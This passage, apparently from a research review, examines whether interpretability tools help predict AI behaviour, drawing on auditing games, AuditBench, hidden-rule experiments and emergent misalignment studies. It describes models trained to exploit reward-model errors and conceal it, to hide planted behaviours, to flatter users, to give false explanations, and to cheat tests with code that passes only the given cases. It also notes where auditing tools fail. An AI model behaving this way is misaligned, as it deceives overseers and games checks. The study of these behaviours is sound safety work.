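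Smith and colleagues' contest is evidence about how best to use a model's internals, but not about whether they predict behaviour. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied, so the detectors were predicting something about the user's text. A program that read only the text might have done just as well. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes closer to predicting behaviour, because it used activations to predict whether an AI agent was about to call an external tool. Again, a probe on the raw activations predicted better than one on sparse autoencoder features, although the features were easier to inspect.

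*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four received a clear yes for prediction. Probing received one for reproducibility, while sparse autoencoders did not receive one on any of the three criteria.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could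 only talk to it. Because the successful teams had both, and simply searching the training data also worked well, the result doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

Human teams can play such a game only once, so researchers began using AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

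Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They used two methods to train in each behavior and two more to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most effective aids did not use the audited model's internals. The best one had another model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools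 lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

Individual cases varied much more. One model in the easiest group expressed skepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent detected this in one of 16 attempts with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With two aids that used only behavior, it detected the skepticism in 15. Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. No tool that read internals helped, but when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

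Sometimes a tool revealed the right information and the auditing agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The success rates therefore measure the tool and the auditor together, and a better auditor might get more from the same internals.

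*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model talked about its bias, the more often an auditor with access only to its behavior identified the bias (correlation 0.79). The pattern was similar when the auditor also had tools that read internals, so the tools do not seem to have compensated for a model's reluctance to talk about its bias.

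### Hidden rules and false explanations

Interpretability tools look unnecessary when a model readily describes its own flaw, and more valuable when it lies about it. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by deciding what each model would say about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third had no training in explaining themselves.

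A forecaster saw a model's decisions in ten cases and had to predict its decisions in others. The table shows the percentage that the forecaster got right with different kinds of help:

| Help in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
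| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact in a case contributed to the decision. It builds on the slope of the model's output, which measures how much the preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the representation of a fact changed slightly. If a car's color is not part of the rule, the slope for color should be close to zero, even if the activations represent the color clearly. The other tools in the table were much worse at separating the facts the model used from those it merely represented. In one analysis, whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but no more than about 2% of the variation in sparse autoencoder scores.

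The model's internals improved prediction here, and they helped most when behavioral evidence was scarce. When the forecaster had only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points for models that gave a false explanation or had no training in explaining themselves. The advantage shrank as the forecaster saw more decisions. A better behavioral method could also provide some of the same gain. A program given the general form of the rules, but no information about the internals, got 77.1% right without an explanation and 78.5% with a false one. Someone who can question the model freely may therefore gain little from its internals, at least when the rule is this simple.

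### Behavior that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behavior that no one had planted. They looked for surprising responses, mostly in conversations with real users, then changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a programming function that returned a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function could return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made such a mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

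A forecaster, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Some forecasters could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two main target models and for forecasters from three companies.

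The tools affected the forecasts, but they misled the forecaster about as often as they helped. Their output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but rarely connected them. When Karvonen and colleagues checked the ordinary-language descriptions for edits that changed the behavior, only 0.6% stated that one caused the other.

This may explain why similar tools did better in some auditing games. Training a model to keep a secret word can leave that word active in its internals even when nothing in the conversation refers to it, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt, but the forecaster needed to know how much it mattered. Relevance patching is designed to estimate this kind of influence, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test it. They barred forecasters from changing activations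 because that would be close to running the experiment whose result the forecasters had to predict.

Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behavior. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. In other cases, a tool might still suggest a cause that nobody would think of.

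Finally, the team trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The models improved substantially and did about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation. But a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behavior as well as the second model could predict its own. The models had therefore learned from the behavioral evidence, with no sign that having the relevant internals helped.

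### Describing a model's character

People often predict an AI model's behaviour from its apparent character, much as they predict one another's. In *AuditBench*, an agent using only ordinary chat identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. Anyone who knows about this concern can predict that the model will withhold information from a user who might harm an animal.

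A description of a model's character can also apply to situations unlike those in training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Few researchers expected this, but it makes more sense if the training changed something like the model's character than if it only taught it to write insecure code.

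Asking a model about its character is a less reliable way to predict its behaviour. Also in 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires did not reliably predict what they did in other tasks. Questionnaires had been the best predictor of adolescents' mental health, so in this respect premise 2 is weaker for models than for people.

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's character more directly from its internals. Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for traits such as sycophancy. The strength of a trait's direction just before a response correlated at about 0.8 with how strongly the response showed the trait. Most of this correlation came from differences between the instructions the researchers had given the models, which a forecaster could have read without examining the activations.

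A study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offers better evidence that internal measurements can add to what behavioural tests predict. The team used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after training like Betley's, and found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted which models would misbehave broadly. In some cases the feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the team's main behavioural test still found no misbehaviour. A more sensitive test might have found some, but the team would have had less reason to run one without the internal measurement.
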